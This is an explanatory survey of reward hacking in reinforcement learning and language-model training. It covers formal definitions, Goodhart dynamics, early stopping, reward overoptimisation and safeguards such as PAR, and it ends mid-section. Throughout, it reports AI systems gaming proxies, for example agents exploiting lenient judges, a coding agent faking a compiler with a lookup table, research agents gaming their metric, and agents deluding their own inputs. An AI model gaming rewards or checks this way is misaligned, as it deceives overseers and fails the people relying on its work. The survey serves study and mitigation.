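# Avoiding reward hacking while improving task performance

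## What it means to improve without reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical score, called the reward. People decide how to compute the reward, but many tasks are hard to turn into a formula, so the reward often only approximates what the designers want. An agent can therefore become very good at collecting reward while getting worse at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Various safeguards against reward hacking exist, but each could also limit how much the agent improves at its task. Whether it does depends a good deal on how hacking and improvement are defined.

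### Policies, rewards and returns

At each step, an agent is in some state and takes an action, which leads to a new state and a reward. In a boat-racing game, the state is the boat's position and everything else on the course, the actions are steering and throttle, and the reward is the points scored. The agent's policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of taking each action in each state, and learning changes this policy.

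A good move may pay off only much later, so the agent's aim is a high return, the total reward that a policy can expect to collect. For a reward function $r$, the return of a policy is

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all random outcomes when the agent follows $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a point ten steps away is worth about 0.6 of a point now, and one point per step forever has a discounted total of 20.

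The subscript $r$ matters because the same policy has a different return under each reward function. The proxy reward, $R$, is the one the agent observes and trains on. The true reward, $R^*$, expresses the intended task, and the agent never sees it. In an experiment, the researchers know $R^*$ and use it only to evaluate the result. Outside experiments, nobody may be able to write it down. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for training language models on a proxy: people's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe.

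A sensible proxy can still go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward was short commutes and the proxy was average speed, which go together under ordinary driving. But a policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps with the self-driving cars. Traffic on the highway sped up while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely, and the true return was about 25 times worse than under an ordinary model of human driving. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players,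 even though it caught fire and rammed other boats.

### Which updates count as hacking

Training proceeds by updates, each of which replaces the current policy $\pi$ with a changed one, $\pi'$. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, define hacking at the level of the update. An update induces reward hacking if

$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad \text{but} \quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi)$$

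Reward hacking means the proxy return goes up while the true return goes down. Both changes are necessary, so an agent whose proxy and true returns both fall is performing worse but not reward hacking.

Switching between three invented policies is enough to show every combination of proxy and true return rising or falling. Written as (proxy return, true return), the starting policy is (2, 2), a genuine improvement is (6, 6), and a reward hack is (9, −1).

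| Update | Proxy return | True return | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to honest improvement | rises, 2 to 6 | rises, 2 to 6 | Real progress |
| Start to hack | rises, 2 to 9 | falls, 2 to −1 | Reward hacking |
| Honest improvement to hack | rises, 6 to 9 | falls, 6 to −1 | Reward hacking |
| Hack to honest improvement | falls, 9 to 6 | rises, −1 to 6 | Real progress that looks like a loss |
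| Honest improvement to start | falls, 6 to 2 | falls, 6 to 2 | Ordinary failure |

An agent that goes back from the hack to honest play loses 3 points of the only return it can observe, so training on the proxy alone gives it no incentive to go back.

Models trained on a flawed proxy often make real progress. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for language models in which both the proxy reward and the true reward are exact. The model must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes its answer into one file, and a second file, which it can also edit, checks the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. Of eight off-the-shelf models trained on the proxy, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at arithmetic.

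A single run can also contain both kinds of update. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe a pattern from earlier experiments: the two returns climb together for a while, and then the true return collapses while the proxy return keeps rising. (When a proxy is provably safe to optimise is a separate matter, and a mathematical one.)

Other researchers define reward hacking differently, and the choice of definition can change the verdict on the same agent. Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a property of two reward functions. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room adds 1 point to the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms by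 1 to 0 on the proxy but loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. The pair is not hackable if the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom. Hackability means that a policy could score better on the proxy while doing worse on the true reward, but as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, it leaves open whether the policy that training actually produces does good or harm.

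Laidlaw and colleagues compare the optimised policy with a fixed base policy, which in their traffic case is a model of human driving. They define hacking as optimising for the proxy and ending up with less true return than the base policy, since the designer would have done better to use the base policy. Suppose an agent starts as the base policy, with a proxy return of 2 and a true return of 2. Training raises both to 6, then raises the proxy return to 7 while the true return falls to 4. The update-level definition counts that last change as a hack, but the base-policy definition does not, because the true return is still above 2.

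Definitions based on smaller units, such as single answers or actions, can classify behavior as hacking even when the true return doesn't fall. Khalifa and colleagues count an answer as hacked if it earns the proxy reward without the true one. By that definition, a model has started to hack if it goes from solving 40 percent of problems honestly to solving 60 percent honestly and cheating on another 10 percent, even though its proxy and true returns have both risen. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) counts as hacking any single state and action where the proxy reward far exceeds the true one. A racing boat that collects a large, pointless bonus on its way to the finish line would qualify, even though it loses nothing by doing so.

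The update-level definition is the most useful for asking whether safety reduces performance, because it compares what the agent could do before the update with what it can do after. Its weakness is that it accepts a model that cheats on some answers but improves on balance. A designer may well object to the 10 percent of faked answers regardless of the averages, so evaluations should report the number of hacked answers alongside the two returns.

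### Two meanings of "losing return"

Suppose a safeguard keeps an agent away from the hack, and the agent ends up with a proxy return of 6 and a true return of 6. An unprotected agent ends up with a proxy return of 9 and a true return of −1. The protected agent is 3 points behind on the proxy reward but 7 points ahead on the true reward. Anyone who plots only the training reward will see the protected agent doing worse.

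The statement that a safeguard "trades off with return" can refer to proxy return or true return. For proxy return, it is true almost by definition, since a hack is attractive only because it scores higher on the proxy, and an agent that refuses the hack gives up that extra score. Only the claim about true return is in dispute, and it is a serious criticism, because it means the safeguard has also stopped the agent partway from (2, 2) to (6, 6), at, say, (4, 4).

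People understandably confuse high proxy return with improvement at the real task, because by one standard it is success. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, discuss a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. They observe that this is a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a clever way to reach its objective, but it is a failure for someone who wants stacked blocks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends that engineers log measures of the real task separately from the training reward.

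### How much improvement survives

A low hacking rate alone is not much of an achievement, because an agent that never learns anything can easily avoid hacks. Experimenters therefore often include a frozen policy, which is the starting policy kept unchanged, to show what no learning would achieve. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a similar case on the Countdown-Code task, where two training methods that did not use the test result produced little hacking but also failed to meaningfully improve the model's arithmetic.

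At the other end of the scale is the oracle policy, which researchers train directly on the true reward. It shows roughly what the same learner could achieve without relying on a proxy. A reference policy is a trusted policy that a safeguard is meant to keep the learner close to. It may be the starting policy, as is common in language-model training, where the learner is penalized for drifting from the model it started as. It may also be separate, such as a record of how people drive.

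With a starting policy and an oracle, the improvement that survives a safeguard becomes a single number, the share of the gap closed:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{J_{R^*}(\pi) - J_{R^*}(\pi_{\text{start}})}{J_{R^*}(\pi_{\text{oracle}}) - J_{R^*}(\pi_{\text{start}})}$$

If the honest policy in the invented example is the oracle, an overcautious agent stuck at (4, 4) has closed (4 − 2) / (6 − 2), or half, of the gap. The hack scores (−1 − 2) / (6 − 2), or −75 percent.

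Laidlaw and colleagues tested a more realistic case, a simulator in which a policy gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patients' health, while the proxy also gives weight to the cost of insulin. In thousands, the true return was −72.6 for the base policy and −43.4 for the oracle. A policy trained on the proxy with no safeguard fell to −599.0. The best safeguarded policy, which was penalized for straying from the situations and actions typical of the base policy, reached −47.6. It closed 25.0 of the 29.2 between the base policy and the oracle, or about 86 percent. The safeguard therefore prevented the steep fall and kept most of the available improvement, though a critic could fairly count the remaining 14 percent as improvement lost to it.

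The ratio of the safeguarded policy's improvement to the oracle's can exceed 100 percent, because the oracle is also a trained policy and training on the true reward can stall. In a small tomato-watering game from the same experiments, the starting score was 5.86, the oracle reached 8.54, and the best safeguarded policy reached 9.17, a ratio of 124 percent. If the oracle barely improves on the starting score, the denominator is tiny and the ratio becomes unstable.

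Research on weak supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one, uses a ratio of the same form. The "performance gap recovered" is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it matches a model trained on correct answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to raise this number. The agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. But even a measure of honest improvement becomes a proxy once someone optimises it, and the agents also tried to game this one. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and told the strong model to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

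### Whose objective the agent keeps

Some safeguards aim to keep an agent true to its "initial objective", but this phrase is also ambiguous. It can mean the true reward $R^*$, which is what the designer intends. It can mean the reward as it behaves on trusted data, which is experience the designers believe to be free of hacks. Or it can mean the agent's own evaluation, which is what its networks currently predict about which behaviour will be rewarded.

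Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, make a related distinction between three specifications. The "ideal specification" is the designer's intention, for instance that a robot move a mug promptly without breaking anything. The "design specification" is the proxy actually built into the system, and the "revealed specification" is what the system does. The design specification covers the whole proxy, including its loopholes, whereas trusted data show only the part where no loophole came up. Rudner and Toner leave out the agent's own evaluation, which some safeguards rely on entirely.

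The CoastRunners boat race shows how an agent can follow its own evaluation and still fail to do what its designers intended. Suppose the designers first collect some ordinary laps as trusted data. On these laps the boats hit targets as they advance, so the points agree with the intention to finish the race. The agent fits a reward model, a network that predicts reward, to the laps, and the model correctly learns that targets are worth points. Later the agent comes across the lagoon, where its reward model predicts a stream of points for circling. The agent's current evaluation therefore rates circling highly, so it keeps circling and never finishes the race, even though its goals haven't changed.

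Opryshko and colleagues propose a safeguard that lets an agent learn from a piece of experience only if the agent's current evaluation does not score the result as worse. They acknowledge that if the reward model has already learned to value the boosts in CoastRunners, this check will not reject policies that exploit them.

In one comparison, the researchers froze the reward model after its initial training, removed the check, and let the policy go on learning from the frozen model's predictions. This matched the oracle in five of seven tasks. But in one of ten runs with a simulated walking robot, the policy found and exploited errors in the frozen model. Its predicted return rose far above what was achievable, while its real performance collapsed. One run is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that an agent can keep its evaluation fixed and still hack it.

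## When higher proxy return stops meaning better performance

Skalse and colleagues found that almost every proxy can reward an agent for getting worse at the task, unless something limits the policies the agent can choose from. A proxy without this flaw would require no safeguards against reward hacking, but because such proxies are so rare, designers have to ask how far an agent can optimize an imperfect one before the true return starts to fall. Researchers have measured this in small simulated environments and in language models.

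### Proxies that are always safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward unhackable if they never rank two available policies in opposite orders. The two rewards can still be unhackable if one scores two policies equally and the other scores them differently. Whether they are unhackable depends on which policies are available.

Two kinds of proxy pass this test easily. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, so it works just as well. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same return, so the agent learns nothing from it. A designer would like something in between, a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but still safe.

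A proxy can sometimes ignore differences in the true reward and still be unhackable. Suppose a cleaning robot's true reward is 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, while the proxy gives 1 point for any room. This pair is unhackable because cleaning more rooms always gives a higher true reward than cleaning fewer. If the kitchen's true reward rises to 3, the pair becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic and bedroom instead of the kitchen then raises the proxy return from 1 to 2 but lowers the true return from 3 to 2.5.

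This robot only chooses whether to clean each of three rooms, so it has eight policies. Most learning agents choose their actions partly at random, and training adjusts the probabilities by small amounts. Unhackability is much more restrictive for these agents. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all stochastic policies, every unhackable pair of reward functions is either equivalent or trivial.

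The reason is geometric. A policy's occupancy measure, $\eta_\pi(s,a)$, is how often, with discounting, the policy visits each combination of state and action. The return is just the reward for each combination multiplied by how often it comes up:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\eta_\pi(s,a)$$

A reward function defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and a policy's return depends on how far its occupancy measure lies in that direction. Let $u$ and $v$ be unit vectors in the directions of the proxy and the true reward, with an angle $\theta > 0$ between them. A small step in the direction $u - v$ changes the proxy return in proportion to $u \cdot (u - v) = 1 - \cos\theta$, which is positive, and the true return in proportion to $v \cdot (u - v) = \cos\theta - 1$, which is negative. So whenever the two directions differ, any policy whose occupancy measure can move in every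 direction can be changed slightly to hack the proxy, raising the proxy return while lowering the true return.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

A finite set of policies has gaps between its members, and there Skalse and colleagues proved that a non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable proxy always exists, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. The proof starts from the true reward and gradually rotates its direction until it ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round. Just before the reversal, the pair ties. The reward function at that moment has blurred a distinction without reversing any, which makes it a safe proxy. (The proof also has to steer the rotation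 away from trivial rewards.)

In the invented example with three policies, the pair of rewards is hackable when the start (2, 2), the honest improvement (6, 6) and the hack (9, −1) are all available. Without the hack, both rewards rank the remaining two policies the same way. The agent can then optimise the unchanged proxy as hard as possible and reach the honest improvement, which has the highest true return available.

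But the removal has to be thorough. A policy that plays honestly 90 percent of the time and hacks 10 percent of the time has a proxy return of 6.3 and a true return of 5.3. Its proxy return is higher than that of a policy that always plays honestly, but its true return is lower, so the two returns still conflict, though less severely.

Unhackability is a very strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because even policies that no training run would ever find count against a proxy. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes won't come across a policy that solves climate change, but the existence of that policy is enough to make the dishwashing reward hackable. In practice, the outcome depends on the path training takes.

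### Why the true return rises before it falls

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains why training on a proxy often does damage only after a period of real progress.

The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, whose corners are the deterministic policies. An agent reaches a side when it stops taking some action altogether, since the action's probability can't fall below zero. Training roughly follows the path that raises the proxy return fastest. In the middle of the polytope, this path runs straight in the proxy's direction, so the true return must also rise if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees.

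Then the path hits a side. The agent can't continue straight ahead, so it slides along the side in whatever direction still raises the proxy. If this direction points away from the true reward, the true return begins to fall.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose a language model can vary the amount of useful content, $x$, and padding, $y$, in its answers. It has at most 1 unit of content to offer and can add up to 2 units of padding. The proxy is $2x + y$, because the grader likes long answers, and the true reward is $2x - y$. The angle between their gradients is about 53 degrees. The steepest path for the proxy adds content and padding in a ratio of two to one until the content runs out, after which the model can raise the proxy only by padding.

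| Point on the path | Content | Padding | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Content runs out | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The proxy was equally wrong about padding throughout. Early on, the gains in content hid the error.

A long path can hit many sides, and each change of direction is another chance for the true return to start falling. The risk is lower when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small. Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true return falls in a large set of experiments in grid worlds, trees and randomly generated environments, with proxies at various angles from the true reward. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true return ended below its earlier peak. In the rest, the policy that optimised the proxy hardest also had the highest true return on the path. The rewards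 were random and the environments tiny, so the figure is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail, but the experiments show that an imperfect proxy can be harmless even when fully optimised.

### Stopping before the fall

If the true return rises and then falls, an obvious remedy is to stop optimizing the proxy at the peak. The agent can't observe the true return, but Karwowski and colleagues showed that a designer who knows an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and true rewards can still work out when to stop.

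Say the agent's next step makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy's direction. In the worst case the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, so that the step makes an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ with it. The true return falls if that total exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. The designer can measure $\cos\varphi$ from how much proxy return the agent gains per unit of distance it moves. So the rule is to stop as soon as

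$$\frac{J_R(\pi_{i+1}) - J_R(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta_{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin\theta \, \lVert R \rVert$$

where $\lVert R \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's arrow, leaving out any part of it that no policy can affect. In the padding example, the threshold is about 1.8. The agent gains 2.2 per unit of distance while it still has content to add and only 1 once it can only pad, so it stops exactly where the true return peaks.

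The gain per unit of distance never increases along the steepest path, so there is no reason to resume after stopping. The rule is guaranteed to pick the policy on the path with the best worst-case true return over every true reward within the angle $\theta$. In the experiments, it prevented the fall in true return every time.

The early-stopping rule also gave up 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It stops when any true reward within the given angle of the proxy could start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If readers of the padded answers valued length as much as the grader rewards it, stopping early would leave them with 2.5 out of a possible 4. In most of the runs, the true reward was never going to fall, so much of the average loss came from stopping unnecessarily. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend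 the method for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

The guarantee also depends on $\theta$. If the real angle is larger than the designer assumed, the agent may in the worst case hack as badly as it would with no rule. The paper suggests estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, which is reasonable where experts can judge the behaviour.

### The curve in language models

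Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores, which serve as the proxy return. Measuring the true return would require people to judge a huge number of answers at every stage of training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the expense by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from most of them. Because the gold model could score any answer cheaply, the researchers could watch the true return throughout. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those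 of the starting policy. With $d$ for the square root of that divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Best-of-$n$ involves no training. The model writes $n$ answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. RL is ordinary reinforcement learning. In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the true return rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

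Gao and colleagues also considered a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise. Optimising this proxy would partly select for high noise, so the true return would rise more slowly than the proxy return, but it would never fall. In practice the true return did fall, so the actual proxy's errors must not have been this kind of noise.

The pattern also appears in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula fits methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the true reward.

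Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. In their simplified model, if the designer allows a KL divergence of $K$ and has $M$ comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

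where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers and $p$ is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling and only adds to the risk of exploiting errors. More data raises the ceiling very slowly: even with $p = 1$, doubling the limit set by 1,000 comparisons would take trillions of them. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain followed the predicted square root of a logarithm closely, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The tests selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

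Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, observed the turning point during actual training. They trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and had another language model compare its answers with those of the starting policy. The trained model's win rate rose until the proxy reward passed a threshold, about 6.0 in this setup, then collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. After one pass through the data, the model trained without protection against reward hacking won 0.4 percent of comparisons on a standard benchmark, where the starting policy by definition scores 50 percent. It therefore also met the definition of reward hacking as ending up worse than a reference policy.

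Their remedy, Preference As Reward (PAR), limits how much the agent can gain from a very high score. It subtracts the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of an answer from the starting policy and squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

An answer that goes from matching the reference to beating it by 3 points gains 0.45. Going from 3 points ahead to 6 adds only 0.04. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to make the early improvements and almost none to chase extreme scores, where the reward model is least reliable.

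PAR won 75 percent of comparisons on the same benchmark, and its proxy reward stayed below the threshold. Here a safeguard that gave up proxy return produced a much better model. Several other safeguards, including one that clipped rewards that were unusually high relative to their running average, did no better than having none. The comparison slightly favors PAR because it uses the final version of each model, and the unprotected model would have done far better if training had stopped near its peak. However, Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking to prevent under GRPO, a training method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The win rate declined late in training, but the proxy reward declined too.

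### Whether more capable agents hack more

A more capable agent is better at maximizing any reward function, including by exploiting its flaws. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether this makes hacking worse. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and trained neural networks of different sizes on each. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true return.

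In four of those five cases the drop was sudden. When the proxy was average traffic speed, smaller networks merged a self-driving car onto the highway and slowed the other drivers slightly. Above a certain size, the network parked the car on the ramp. Someone extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this. The researchers also trained models for longer, gave them finer control over the car, and gave them better information about infections. The true return tended to fall in these cases too, though only slightly in the last one.

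In Riverraid, by contrast, greater skill raised both the proxy and the true reward. The proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned them more points. However, some agents found a bug that kept the plane safely motionless at the start.

Later work on language models doesn't show a simple trend with model size either. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the true return peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, while a weaker model graded the answers against a checklist. They tracked how often the grader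 gave new credit for an item that three stronger models all rejected. This rate began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes.

Reward hacking seems to require a minimum level of ability. In the training environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model hacked only 8 percent of the time, and direct probes showed that it was also poor at modelling the evaluator. But ability alone doesn't determine how often a model hacks. In one comparison, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B modelled the evaluator best of all the variants, yet hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models.

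Among finished coding agents, the more capable ones often appear to hack less. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of test inputs. Most failures were less blatant, and a weak model that writes fragile code without cheating will also show a gap between visible and hidden tests, so some of the trend probably reflects competence rather than hacking. The worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, and giving agents more attempts to refine their code did not reliably close them.

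*EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, reports that hacking declined as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more on ambiguous problems. It also raises the possibility that hacking moves to harder tasks rather than declining overall.

Finished models differ in much more than capability, so comparisons between them are hard to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, does not infer any general effect of scale from them. It does cite a more closely matched pair of models on a tool-use benchmark, where DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. This suggests that the kind of training may matter more than size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites recent work arguing that whether an agent chooses an exploit or the honest solution depends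 on their relative complexity and on how well the agent can search. That would explain why extra capability helped in Riverraid and hurt in traffic.

### What it takes for the two aims to conflict

Optimising a proxy damages performance only if training can reach a policy whose proxy return overstates its performance, and goes far enough to get there. How soon that happens depends on how closely the proxy and true rewards agree along the way.

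Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the best evidence on which policies training can reach. They trained a small model on maths problems with another language model as the judge. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket, as correct. But a model can only be rewarded for a loophole it tries, and the original model almost never wrote such answers. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses matched any of 14 known tricks. In three control runs of 300 steps without added examples of the tricks, the model never learned to exploit the judge.

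The researchers then added examples of the tricks to the model's earlier training data. For each trick, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation took hold, the model first exploited the trick with the highest product. The judge's error rate alone predicted the first trick in only 6 of those runs. The runs used GRPO, so GRPO does not generally prevent hacking, even though Fu and colleagues saw none with it.

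The model learned to exploit the judge only on hard problems, those the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On an easy problem, several honest answers in a group earn the reward, so a trick that the judge accepts scores little better than the rest. On a hard problem, the trick may be the only answer the judge accepts, and training then reinforces it strongly. This fits the suspicion that hacking shifts to harder tasks as models become more capable, since tricks gain little on problems a model can already solve.

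*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines theoretically how far an agent can safely optimise a fixed, imperfect reward for outcomes in a complex world. Under the paper's assumptions, random or simple behaviour is safe because causing a disaster takes skill, but a sufficiently capable agent does cause one. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the disaster and still yields valuable results. The best policy on the rise-and-fall curves is likewise somewhere in the middle, but that point is hard to find. Fu and colleagues located their threshold of 6.0 by checking the win rate, a stand-in for the true reward that the agent never sees in training.

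A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward is not enough to prevent reward hacking. Pan and colleagues found that most of their proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, including some that led to hacking. A better proxy does allow training to continue longer before performance declines. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the weak grader, performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, performance was still improving when training ended.

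Even the stronger grader could check only what was on the checklist. Judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges who compared the answers without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

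## Agents that judge changes by their present goals

Stopping early and capping the reward both limit how hard an agent optimises a flawed proxy, while an older line of theory focuses on how the agent makes choices. If an agent can alter its own program, including the part that stores its goal, the easiest way to get a high score is to replace the goal with one that any outcome satisfies. Current utility optimisation is meant to prevent this by having the agent judge every change to itself using the goals it has now rather than those it would have afterwards.

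In this literature, the goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history of events. Reward is a special case in which the utility of a history is the latest reward. In theory, judging changes by the present goal protects that goal without reducing performance. But the proof assumes that the agent plans perfectly, and a flawed goal still leads to flawed results.

### From the Gödel machine to the delusion box

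*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite would bring higher utility than leaving the program as it is. One part of the program works on the task while another searches for such a proof, and the program carries out the rewrite once it finds one. It can even replace its utility function if it first proves that the new one is better according to the old one.

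If the program were left unchanged, it would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later, so a proof that rewriting now is better than leaving it unchanged also accounts for those later rewrites. Schmidhuber concludes that each accepted rewrite is globally optimal, given the machine's axioms and its initial search method.

This caution means the machine must pass up every improvement that it can't prove, either because it runs out of time or because no proof exists. (Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.) Schmidhuber replies that where no proof exists, humans can't do much either. That seems hasty, since engineers adopt plenty of improvements based on tests alone.

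Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that they would also protect those functions, because a change of goal affects everything the system does afterward. For example, a book-loving agent that acquired the goal of burning books would work against all it had valued. He allowed a few exceptions, such as that an agent might add a preference for costly retaliation to its utility function and show it to others as a deterrent.

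Omohundro also saw that an agent could protect the wrong goal. For example, a chess robot might keep a count of its wins in memory. If its utility is the size of that number, the robot can increase the number directly without playing chess. Omohundro proposed defining utility by what should happen in the world. But an agent gets information about the world only through its observations, and it may be able to tamper with those too.

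*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studied this problem with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own inputs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out Ring and Orseau's argument that a reward-seeking agent will use the box. If the agent gives probability $P$ to the box existing, using it is worth at least $P$, because a working box delivers the maximum reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most $rP + (1 - P)$, where $r$ is the average reward from working without the box. With $r = 0.8$, using the box is worth more once $P$ passes about 0.83, and exploration can bring $P$ as close to 1 as necessary. The agent then stops doing anything useful, even though its goal hasn't changed.

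In Hibbard's solution, the agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of that model. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, so he judges their happiness by his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. A false picture of happy dogs would not satisfy him if he knew it was false.

The designers still have to describe in advance what the utility function refers to, such as people and their health, and the agent's learned model may contain nothing that matches. Hibbard supports the proposal with two examples but gives no general proof. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a counterexample in which an agent with a state-based utility function still deludes itself, since some utility functions assign high value to self-delusion itself.

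### Three ways to value a change

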